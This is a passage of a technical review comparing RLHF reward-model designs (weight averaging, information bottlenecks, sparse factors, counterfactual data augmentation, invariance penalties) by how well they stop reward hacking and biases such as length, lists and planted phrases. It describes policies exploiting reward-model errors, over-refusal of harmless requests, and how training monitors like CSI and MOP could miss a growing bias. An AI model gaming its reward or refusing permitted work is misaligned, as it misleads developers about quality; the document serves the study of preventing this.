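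Ramé and colleagues connect their argument to research on invariance, which looks for features that predict the right answer across different environments, because such features are more likely to be real causes of quality. But WARM's runs all use the same preference data, so agreement between them shows only that models reliably learn a feature from that data, not whether the feature makes responses better.

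A better test would use members trained on data from different groups of raters, which Ramé and colleagues suggest as an extension. A preference found in only one group would then have a low p, but a preference for long answers that all the groups share would remain after averaging.

### The summarisation experiments

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on TL;DR summaries, using preference labels from PaLM-L, a large Google language model prompted to imitate human judgement. They trained ten small reward models on these labels and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries from other policies. WARM with M members averaged the weights of the M most accurate models.

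They measured quality in two ways. A larger, separately pretrained reward model gave each summary a "control reward", much like the gold score in other experiments, and PaLM-L compared summaries directly. Since PaLM-L had also produced the training labels, any preference it had for a surface feature would count as quality in its comparisons.

In the Best-of-N tests, one policy produced up to 8 summaries per post and another up to 1,000. The summaries WARM chose earned a higher control reward than those chosen by the two best single models or a two-member ensemble, and WARM's gain was larger with six members than with two. WARM's choices won up to 92.5% of comparisons against randomly selected summaries. Quality kept improving as the number of summaries grew, so there was no overoptimisation for WARM to prevent.

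Overoptimisation did appear when Ramé and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The control reward first rose and then collapsed. It stayed high for longer with WARM, and averaging more reward models delayed the collapse further. The policy trained on an ensemble of two reward models collapsed early and reached a lower control reward than the policy trained on two models with averaged weights. Ramé and colleagues plot these declines but don't state when each began.

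The policy trained with six averaged reward models did best after 3,500 steps, when it won 99.8% of comparisons against the initial policy and 79.4% against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse more than averaging six but did not raise the peak, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. WARM also performed better when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

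These are large improvements over a single reward model. The comparison with ensembles is weaker, because Ramé and colleagues tested only a two-member ensemble that averaged scores, not larger ensembles or the conservative rules.

*WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models* found that WARM works best with a lower KL coefficient (β) than a single reward model, because the policy can move further before quality collapses. This is a disadvantage when the averaged models share a bias, because the same reward bonus raises the bias rate further when β is lower. The policy may therefore show more of the bias even if it is better overall.

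Ramé and colleagues did not measure summary length or any other named bias in the tuned policies. They acknowledge that if every reward model in the average relies mainly on length, WARM will probably do so too, and they suggest combining it with methods designed to remove spurious features. In a later experiment by Hahm and colleagues, PPO with a WARM reward model increased the share of responses showing a planted bias to 100%.

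### Merging experts inside one reward model

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) obtains its members from a single training run. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. In the layers they modify, Fu and Xue make eight copies of this block, called experts, and train the enlarged model on preference data. One shared expert processes every token and supplies 75% of the block's output. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven experts for each token, and these supply the rest. The experts start out identical and diverge as they process different tokens.

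After training, Fu and Xue merge the experts back into one ordinary block:

merged block = 0.75 × shared expert + weighted sum of the other seven, with weights adding up to 0.25

The seven weights start equal, and a short calibration then adjusts them to predict the labels on 1,000 pairs from the reward model's training data. The calibration runs for at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so a standard optimiser such as Adam would probably change the weights by only a few per cent, leaving the result close to a fixed average. A longer calibration would not necessarily remove biases, because an expert that rewards length predicts the labels well if the raters preferred longer responses.

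Training the merged model takes about twice as long as training an ordinary reward model, while training an ensemble of four takes four times as long. The merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary one, but the ensemble takes about four times as long.

Fu and Xue tested the design with PPO on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with human preference labels, using reward models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and a gold reward model of 13 billion. With an ordinary reward model based on TinyLlama, the gold score rose early and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising. With UMM-RM, the gold score peaked higher and then declined, but ended well above the ordinary model's. The UMM-RM versions with four or six active experts generally had higher gold scores than four-member ensembles and a three-member WARM model.

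The differences were smaller when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the final responses. The policy trained with the six-expert version had a win rate of about 58% against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, 52% against the one trained with the mean of an ensemble, and only 54% against the initial policy. The policy trained with the four-expert version had a win rate of 47% against the ensemble-mean policy. Fu and Xue did not include WARM in these comparisons.

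It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from merging. With four active experts, the gold score reached high levels earlier under the merged model than under the unmerged model, and then stayed fairly stable. With six, the gold score under the merged model reached a higher peak but then declined, while under the unmerged model it generally kept rising. When the shared expert's weight was 0.1, the training reward rose late in training while the gold score fell. At 0.9, the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings tested.

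Fu and Xue tracked rewards, accuracy and win rates, but not the bias rate of any feature. Their gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it judged, so it could give high scores to a bias it shares with them. They name response length and stock phrases as patterns that individual experts might learn to reward, and hope that merging will dilute them. This could work for a pattern that only one or two of the seven routed experts have learned. But the shared expert is meant to learn preferences that hold across all kinds of instruction, which could include a preference for longer answers, and the merged model would then give that bias its largest weight.

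## Does squeezing irrelevant information out of the reward model stop the growth?

An information bottleneck needs only one trained reward model, whereas ensembles and weight averaging need several to reveal which features a reward model has picked up by accident. The bottleneck limits how much the model can encode about a response before scoring it, so that the model keeps what predicts the raters' choices and discards the rest.

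*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to reward modelling. Policies tuned with its reward model gave better and shorter answers than policies tuned with an ordinary one. But "irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the labels, so a bias that most raters share counts as relevant.

### How InfoRM limits information

The mutual information between two quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let X stand for the responses, Y for the label and S for what the reward model records about the responses. InfoRM aims to maximise

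I(S; Y) − α × I(X; S | Y)

The first term is the information S contains about the label, and the second is all the other information S contains about the responses. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty on this extra information. (The paper calls it β, which is also the symbol for the KL coefficient.)

Neither term is practical to compute, so InfoRM optimises a bound on the objective. Its encoder, a language model with an extra output layer, gives each response a list of means m(x) and a list of noise levels v(x). The latent vector, which is all that the rest of the model receives, is

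s = m(x) + v(x) × ε

where ε is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution. A small network, the decoder, turns s into the reward r. Training maximises the average over preference pairs of

log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − α × [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)]

The first part is the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective. Each KL term measures how far a response's latent distribution lies from a fixed prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. These terms are separate from the KL penalty on the policy. For a coordinate with mean m and standard deviation v, the term equals ½(m² + v² − 1 − ln v²). If the encoder gave every response a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, the KL terms would be zero and the latent vector would carry no information.

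Suppose the encoder uses one coordinate to record whether a response is a list, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is +2 for lists and −2 for other responses, the noisy value has the right sign 98% of the time, and each response incurs a penalty of 2α. Shrinking the means to +0.1 and −0.1 reduces the penalty to 0.005α, but the sign is then right only 54% of the time. Training therefore favours the larger means only if they improve label prediction enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

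### Which biases the bottleneck can drop

Suppose one response in every pair is a list, and raters prefer the list in a share q of the pairs. If each side is equally likely to win, the feature carries this much information about the label:

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

A feature that agrees with the label in 55% of pairs carries about 0.007 bits of information about it, and one that agrees in 99% carries about 0.92 bits, so the second is roughly 130 times as useful to the encoder.

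In the same example, suppose the coordinate's mean is +m for lists and −m for other responses, with m small. The preference term then improves by at most about m²(2q − 1)², while the penalty is αm². The encoder should therefore drop the feature unless (2q − 1)² is greater than α.

| Pairs in which the feature agrees with the label | Information about the label | The encoder keeps the feature if α is below |
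|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 0.01 |
| 66% | 0.08 bits | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.96 |

Miao and colleagues tried values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for α and got the best results at 0.1. At that value, by this calculation, a feature would need to agree with the label in about 66% of pairs to be kept. Compression drops weak cues first and keeps a bias that predicts the labels well. It works best against features with almost no link to the labels, such as a word that happened to appear in a few preferred responses. It would also drop a weak but genuine sign of quality.

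The cut-off applies only to a feature that has its own coordinate. A real encoder can add a weak cue to a coordinate that already carries stronger evidence, and the penalty then shrinks the cue without removing it. Shrinking the cue doesn't help if the penalty shrinks the reward for quality by the same proportion.

The bottleneck may also fail to separate two features that usually occur together. Miao and colleagues argue that raters like detailed answers, that detail makes an answer longer, and that length itself is irrelevant. If the encoder can recognise detail, length adds little information and the training objective favours dropping it. If detail is hard to recognise, length may be the better predictor and be kept instead. We can't tell from the labels alone which of the two the raters cared about, so separating them takes something more, such as altered training pairs or causal assumptions.

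### InfoRM under PPO

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM with a gold reward model based on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the learned reward models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion. All the training prompts came from AlpacaFarm. As in Coste and colleagues' experiment, one version of the preference data had 25% of its labels flipped at random.

With the ordinary reward model, the gold score fell late in PPO while the learned reward kept rising, and flipped labels made training much less stable. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising with or without flipped labels. A KL penalty helped the ordinary model at first, but coefficients above 0.001 lowered the final gold score considerably, and InfoRM did better than the ordinary model at every coefficient tested. The ordinary model also deteriorated when PPO used prompts from Flan, a different collection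 of instructions, but InfoRM did not.

Random label flips are an easier test for InfoRM than a bias that raters share, as they are for ensembles and WARM. A reward model can fit random flips only by memorising individual pairs, which InfoRM's noise and penalty discourage.

The next experiments used human preferences. Miao and colleagues tuned Vicuna-7B with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and ran a separate experiment on TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives the InfoRM policy's win rate, counting ties as half a win, against the starting model and against policies tuned with other reward models at their best settings.

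| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71% | 70% | 64% | 82% |
| Ordinary reward model | 71% | 70% | 61% | 79% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 65% | 66% | 56% | 79% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 60% | 67% | 56% | 75% |
| WARM | 58% | 69% | 51% | 72% |

InfoRM won every comparison, though its lead over WARM on AlpacaFarm was negligible. A policy tuned with both InfoRM and WARM beat one tuned with WARM alone in 68% of harmlessness comparisons and lost in 8%, which suggests that the two methods correct partly different errors.

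InfoRM's gains did not come from predicting the training raters better, since it was 73.7% accurate on held-out helpfulness pairs and the ordinary reward model was 73.6% accurate. The difference was larger on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions far from the training data, where InfoRM scored 46.9% and the ordinary model 40.6%. A developer who compared the two only on held-out preference pairs would have had no reason to expect them to produce different policies.

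Length is the only spurious feature that Miao and colleagues tracked during PPO. On a dozen sets of prompts, the policy tuned with InfoRM wrote significantly shorter responses than the policy tuned with the ordinary reward model. It also had the higher win rate, so slower optimisation alone doesn't explain the difference. But because the comparison is with another tuned policy rather than the starting model, it is evidence that length grew more slowly, not that it stopped growing. Some of the gap may have come from the long, repetitive text that an overoptimised policy can produce, in which case InfoRM prevented a collapse without necessarily removing the bonus for length.

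Miao and colleagues also found that InfoRM reduced excessive caution, where a model refuses harmless requests. Their evidence is a set of example responses, and they did not measure how often each policy refused.

### Outliers as a warning sign

The latent space can also help identify unusual responses. The penalty packs the vectors of ordinary responses into a compact region, so a response of an unfamiliar kind tends to stand out. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark responses that showed excessive caution, ignored the user's request or repeated meaningless text. Most of the marked responses lay far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's latent space. Distance was a much less reliable sign of these faults in an ordinary reward model's internal representation.

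They turned this into a measure called the Cluster Separation Index, or CSI. It groups the tuned policy's responses into clusters and finds the distance d from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting model. Then

CSI = sum over clusters of (responses in the cluster × d)

With the ordinary reward model, CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 of PPO on the helpfulness data and stayed high, while with InfoRM as the reward model CSI remained much lower. A developer can therefore use InfoRM to monitor training against a different reward model. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping when CSI changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

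Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced CSI with a statistical test. They measure how far each latent vector lies from the centre of the starting model's responses:

D = √((s − s₀)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − s₀))

Here s₀ is the mean of the starting model's latent vectors and C is their covariance matrix, which gives distance more weight in directions where these vectors vary little. If they are roughly normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, and the test flags any response whose D² falls in the top 1% of that distribution. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). In the follow-up's experiments with four language models, MOP rose sharply when the kinds of responses that GPT-4 marked began to appear.

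These measures detect strange responses, but a spurious bias can grow without making any single response strange. Suppose the latent vector has 128 coordinates, one of which records whether a response is a list, and lists make up 10% of the starting model's responses. The average D² is 128, and the test flags responses above about 168. The list coordinate adds 9 to D² for a list, compared with 1 for the average response, so a typical list has a D² of only 136. If the policy started answering every prompt with a list, MOP would rise from 1% to about 3%, which a developer watching for a sharp jump would probably miss.

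### Penalising distance in the latent space

The follow-up's main addition is a penalty on the policy during PPO, which Miao and colleagues call information bottleneck latent regularisation, or IBL. The policy maximises

reward − γ × D

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A KL penalty works on the probabilities of individual tokens. If the policy finds a wording that the reference policy would rarely use, it pays for the change even when the meaning stays the same. IBL charges nothing for new wording that leaves the latent vector where it was, so the policy has more freedom to improve.

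The policy is also free to change anything the encoder does not record. Such a change earns no reward from InfoRM, but nothing limits it if it accompanies a feature that InfoRM rewards. Because D measures each response's distance from the centre, IBL can even favour a feature that is already common. In the example above, D is about 11.7 for a list and 11.3 for other responses, so the penalty lowers the bonus for lists by about 0.4γ. If lists had made up 90% of the starting responses, the same calculation would raise their bonus by 0.4γ.

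Miao and colleagues prove that IBL is equivalent to a cautious form of reinforcement learning that lowers the reward where data are sparse. The penalty has nearly the same form as the uncertainty estimate in AdvPO and, like AdvPO, is weak against features that are well represented in the data. The proof also assumes that the preference data came from the starting model, but in the experiments the data came from Anthropic's existing datasets, while the starting models had been tuned on ShareGPT conversations.

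The experiments used Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The table shows win rates against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. GPT-4 again judged the responses, and ties count as half a win. PKU-SafeRLHF is a set of prompts about harmful or unsafe subjects.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, InfoRM | Helpfulness, InfoRM with IBL | PKU-SafeRLHF, InfoRM | PKU-SafeRLHF, InfoRM with IBL |
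|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 77% | 78% | 58% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 84% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 77% | 48% | 57% |
| Llama3-8B | 76% | 82% | 48% | 62% |

Even without IBL, InfoRM was far ahead on helpfulness. On the safety prompts, InfoRM alone lost slightly to the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty for two of the four models, and it also lost for the same two on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts. The bottleneck left some errors that PPO could exploit. During training on the harmlessness data, the InfoRM policy's win rate against the starting model fell in the later stages, and some responses drifted away from the starting model's region of the latent space.

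IBL reduced this remaining drift and made the win rate more stable. On helpfulness, it clearly outperformed adding a KL penalty to InfoRM, with the IBL policy winning 51% to 62% of comparisons and losing 13% to 17%. On harmlessness, its advantage was much smaller. For Mistral-7B, for example, the IBL policy won 33% and lost 27%. IBL also helped less when Miao and colleagues used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which made reward hacking rarer. On helpfulness, the IBL policy then won 26% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 24%.

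Response length followed the same pattern as in 2024. On two sets of prompts with Llama2-7B, InfoRM led to much shorter responses than the ordinary reward model, and IBL shortened them further. Length was again the only spurious feature measured throughout PPO, and the comparison was again between tuned policies. Neither paper reports results for a bias closely tied to quality in the preference data, the case where a bottleneck is most likely to fail. A 2026 comparison later tested InfoRM on such a bias.

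### Sparse factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also restrict what the reward model records, but they do it by making most of the record zero. Their model, BNRM, computes

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ measures how strongly one factor appears in the response, and each Φ is the weight of that factor across the whole dataset. Neither can be negative, so a factor can only add to the reward. Training pulls both towards zero, so a response should activate only a few factors, and a factor that helps with only a few training pairs should end up with almost no weight.

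Like compression, sparsity keeps a spurious factor if it predicts the labels, as length does when raters consistently prefer long answers. But BNRM makes such a factor easier to find, because a developer can inspect the responses that activate it.

Duan and colleagues measured length bias on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for BNRM. This reduction is large, but it was measured on a fixed set of responses, not on the policy after optimisation. Because the longer responses are worse, a reward model that tracked only quality would probably have shown a correlation of zero or below.

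They also used BNRM to tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO. GPT-4.1 judged the tuned policy the winner in 50% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and the loser in 22%. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses and on average preferred the tuned policy in 51% and the starting model in 31%. The tuned policy's average score on eight standard benchmarks rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, but two reading and trivia tests account for nearly all of the gain. For a second starting model, the average rose only from 62.1% to 62.3%, and accuracy on one common-sense reasoning test fell by 12 points. Duan and colleagues do not report the length or format of the tuned policy's responses, so it is unclear whether the reward model's weaker length bias carried over to the policy.

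### Removing information about named categories

*GUARD*, a 2025 workshop paper, lets the developer choose what counts as irrelevant, whereas a bottleneck learns this from the labels. The developer names a set of sensitive categories, and the reward model is trained to minimise the mutual information between its scores and those categories. The training is adversarial, which generally means that a second model is trained to predict the category from the reward while the reward model is trained to prevent this.

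GUARD can remove a bias that a bottleneck would keep. If a category predicts the label in 99% of pairs, InfoRM's training strongly favours keeping information about it, while GUARD's training still pushes that information out. The drawback is that a category may be linked to real differences in quality, and scores that carry no information about the category cannot reflect those differences either.

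*GUARD* reports almost no bias on two tests of social stereotypes, and smaller disparities between categories after PPO on Anthropic's preference data. The PPO runs also included an extra reward for curiosity, meant to keep the responses diverse, so the debiased reward model may not account for all of the improvement. The method also doesn't address features that the developer has not named.

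## Does changing the training pairs or adding causal constraints stop the growth?

Preference labels alone can't separate what makes a response better from features that often appear alongside it, such as length, lists or stock phrases. Some reward model designs try to fix this by changing the training pairs so that these features no longer go together with good content. Others constrain which features can affect the score.

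Policies tuned with these reward models have written much shorter responses and used planted phrases less often than policies tuned with ordinary reward models. There is less evidence that a bias stopped growing, because most of the experiments don't report how common the feature was before optimisation.

### A causal picture of preference labels

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a causal diagram to show what can influence the label on a pair of responses. One arrow runs to the label from how well each response answers the prompt. If raters are biased, a second arrow runs to the label from surface features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. A good reward model should behave as if the second arrow did not exist.

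If the better response is always the longer one, we can't tell from preference data whether the second arrow exists, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. The training data needs to include pairs in which the better response is shorter, or in which two equally good responses differ in length.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

To train RRM ("robust reward model"), Liu and colleagues create new pairs by moving existing responses to other prompts. They label a response written for the prompt as better than one written for a different prompt, and two responses written for other prompts as a tie.

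Take two prompts, "How do I boil an egg?" and "Why is the sky blue?". Each has a preferred response in list format and a rejected one in plain prose, so lists win both original pairs. Under the egg prompt, the new pairs are:

| First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Egg, list | Sky, list | Egg wins |
| Egg, list | Sky, prose | Egg wins |
| Egg, prose | Sky, list | Egg wins |
| Egg, prose | Sky, prose | Egg wins |
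| Sky, list | Sky, prose | Tie |

The sky prompt gives five more pairs in the same way. Among the eight new pairs with a winner, half of the winners and half of the losers are lists. A reward model that only preferred lists would do no better than chance on these pairs.

The full method uses responses from two other prompts at a time, which adds eight pairs with a winner and six ties for every original pair. The original pairs remain in the data, so the bias weakens but does not vanish. Suppose lists win 60% of the original pairs in which only one response is a list. Fitting those pairs alone gives lists a bonus of about 0.41. If the reward model recognises off-topic responses so easily that the eight pairs with a winner have no effect on this bonus, the six ties reduce it to about 0.06. By the exponential formula, lists that started at 10% of responses would then rise to 13% at β = 0.2,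 compared with 46% before the correction. At β = 0.02, they would still rise to 66%.

Another limitation is that every new pair contains at least one off-topic response, so only the original, biased pairs compare two on-topic responses. A flexible reward model could learn to reward lists only in on-topic responses and still fit every new pair. Since a policy's responses are nearly always on topic, they would still earn the bonus for lists. The experiments suggest that this does not fully happen in practice, at least for length.

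### What RRM did to length and planted phrases

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs. The preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of them. They generated new pairs, checked a random half of these with an ordinary reward model and kept the ones it predicted poorly. The final set had 2.4 million pairs, and the preferred and rejected responses were much more balanced in length.

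Both reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 52% to 66%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 95% to 91%.

The next table gives the win rates and lengths (in characters) of the responses obtained with each reward model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for differences in length.

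| Method | Reward model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 3,072 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 1,770 | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| DPO | Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| DPO | RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |

The paper's best-known result, a rise in the length-controlled win rate from 33.46% to 52.49%, comes from the DPO policies. Their ordinary win rate rose by only about two points, so most of the improvement comes from giving similarly appealing answers in fewer words. DPO also puts limited pressure on the reward model here. The reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, and the policy trained on those fixed pairs, so it couldn't find new responses that the reward model overrates, as it could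 with PPO or GRPO.

Average response length did not rise between 8 and 64 draws with either RRM or the ordinary reward model, so the constant length with RRM does not show that RRM stopped the growth. With the ordinary model, length had presumably levelled off before 8 draws. When Liu and colleagues used smaller reward models, the responses RRM selected grew from 1,749 to 1,870 characters. They do not give the average length before selection, so the table shows only that RRM favours length much less than an ordinary reward model does.

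They also planted a bias by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, and trained both reward models on the modified data. They then added the same words at random to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of a policy's responses and ran Best-of-N. Since the words were unrelated to quality, an unbiased reward model would leave their rate unchanged. A model that always ranked responses with these words first would raise the rate from 5% to 34% with 8 draws and to 96% with 64. RRM selected responses with the planted words less often than the ordinary reward model did, and a similar test with an emoji had the same outcome. These tests measure the bias rate directly, but they show only that RRM reduced the growth relative to an ordinary model.

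RRM treats every preference that does not depend on the prompt as spurious. Liu and colleagues point out that this is wrong for safety, since a harmful response may be bad whatever the question. RRM's rules can label a safe and an unsafe response as tied, or label the unsafe one as the winner because it is on topic. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering out such pairs.

### Rewriting one quality at a time

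RRM mostly teaches a reward model to recognise relevance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also targets other qualities. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list what makes an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. The better version is labelled as preferred in the resulting training pair.

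Suppose an accurate answer is a list, and the rewritten answer is the same list with a factual error. Both are lists, so any bonus for lists cancels and only accuracy can explain the label. Training on such a pair raises the reward for accuracy relative to the bonus for lists, which also helps, though it doesn't reduce that bonus directly.

Crome adds tied pairs to target surface features. In the main version, each pair places two answers under an unrelated question, as in RRM, but Crome also includes the rewritten answers. Improving one quality of an answer often changes something else, so a clearer version may also be longer. Labelling the two versions a tie under an unrelated question discourages the reward model from rewarding the extra length.

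With Δ as the difference between the two scores in a pair, the loss has two parts:

loss = sum over pairs with a winner of −log σ(Δ) + λ × sum over tied pairs of −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first part is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The second part is smallest when the two scores are equal, rising from 0.69 at Δ = 0 to 0.81 at Δ = 1 and 1.13 at Δ = 2. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1, which weights the two parts equally.

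The tied pairs have the same gap as RRM's, since neither answer is on topic. Srivastava and colleagues also tried on-topic ties, in which a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping its original style. This version did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model still ranks responses correctly after meaning-preserving changes such as paraphrasing. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. On-topic ties thus seem to protect better against surface changes, but they need rewrites that match the content exactly, and Srivastava and colleagues say theirs did not always do so.

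With reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for an ordinary model. To test Best-of-N selection, Srivastava and colleagues sampled responses to all 2,985 RewardBench prompts and had GPT-4 compare the ones each reward model selected.

| Draws | Opponent | Crome wins | Crome loses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ordinary reward model | 28% | 14% | 58% |
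| 4 | RRM | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| 32 | Ordinary reward model | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| 32 | RRM | 45% | 22% | 33% |

Crome's lead grew with the number of draws, which suggests that its errors were harder to exploit. It led RRM and the ordinary model by almost the same margin, so RRM's selections may have been little better than the ordinary model's in this set-up. In further Best-of-N tests, Crome selected fewer harmful responses and more correct solutions to mathematics problems. Srivastava and colleagues did not tune a policy by reinforcement learning or measure length, format or any other bias in the selected responses.

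They also prove, for a simplified model, that the error in the learned reward depends only weakly on the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a quality never changes a spurious feature. Their own example violates this assumption, because making an answer clearer also makes it longer, and the tied pairs have to compensate for this.

### Rewriting for length alone

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, apply the same idea to one known bias, length. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write two kinds of variant. One kind keeps a response's meaning but matches the length of the other response in the pair. The other kind keeps the response's length but makes its content worse.

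Kim and colleagues first used the length-matched variants to test whether length drove the preference in each original pair. They scored the pair with a reference reward model, replaced one response with its length-matched variants and scored the pair again. They counted a preference as driven by length if it reversed in more than half of these comparisons, and 47% of the pairs met this criterion.

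The reward model was then trained on the reversed pairs. If long response A beat short response B, but a shortened A lost to B, the new pair labels B as better than the shortened A. Other pairs teach the reward model to prefer a response to a degraded version of the same length. Both responses in every new pair have about the same length, so length cannot explain the label.

The reversed labels come from the reference reward model, so its other biases can pass into the new data. About half of the new pairs contain a degraded variant, which always loses, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o-mini's rewriting style as well as the worse content. Crome partly avoids this problem because its rewrites can win or lose.

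Kim and colleagues measured length in policies tuned with PPO. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they also reported the starting policy's length. Win rates are against Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, ordinary model retrained on the new pairs | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

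PPO with the ordinary reward model left length almost unchanged from its starting value, so there was no growth to prevent. With the corrected reward model, length fell by nearly half while the win rate rose. A reward model that ignored length would cause this drop in length only if the policy's shorter responses tended to be better. If they didn't, the correction probably replaced the reward model's preference for longer responses with a preference for shorter ones.

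The reward model's own test results are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues tested it on pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and selected those in which people preferred a much shorter response. Accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which removes the preference for length but is no better than guessing. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 51%, also close to chance. The tuned policy's gains are therefore hard to attribute to more accurate judgements of quality. They also come from a single small base model.

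### Penalising dependence on a named feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) leaves the training pairs as they are and adds a penalty to the loss. Ideally, a response's reward would stay the same if only its length changed, a property called counterfactual invariance. Testing this directly requires two versions of each response that differ only in length, which are hard to obtain, so the method enforces a weaker condition, that rewards have the same distribution at every length.

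The developer names a feature and sorts the responses into bins by its value. Training then minimises

preference loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of the difference between their reward distributions

The measure of difference, maximum mean discrepancy, can detect a difference in the spread of the rewards as well as in their average.

Like GUARD's condition, this one can penalise a reward model that is already fair. Suppose 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good, and the reward model gives 1 to every good answer and 0 to every poor one. The model ignores length, but its average reward is 0.7 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones. The penalty pushes these averages together, which lowers the reward for long answers because of their length.

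Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which compares bins separately within the preferred responses and within the rejected ones. If raters choose only on quality, this largely avoids the problem, because it compares good answers with other good answers. But if raters favour length, some long answers were preferred only because they were long. A fair reward model would give these answers lower scores, and the conditional penalty would push the scores back up, which could preserve part of the length bias.

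All the main experiments used PPO to tune Llama-3 8B and measured the bias in the resulting policies. In the clearest test, Wang and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the preferred response 80% of the time and in the rejected response otherwise. After PPO, they drew 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
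|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Penalty on all responses together | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

Although the result fell from 93% to 20%, the share of individual responses with the phrase may have fallen much less. If a policy used the phrase in 97% of its responses to every prompt, all 50 responses would contain it on only about 22% of prompts. If it always used the phrase on some prompts and never on others, a result of 20% would mean that 20% of responses contained it. The starting policy already tended to use the phrase, because its training included the preferred responses, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often. The test therefore doesn't show whether the phrase became more or less common during PPO.

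Their discrimination test does include the starting policy. Each policy makes decisions about people, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant, and the scores estimate how strongly age, race and gender affect its answers. Explicit questions state these attributes, while implicit ones give only an age and a name. Lower scores mean less discrimination.

| Policy | Explicit questions | Implicit questions |
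|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.007 | 0.334 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| PPO, conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 |
| PPO, penalty on all responses together | 0.009 | 0.107 |

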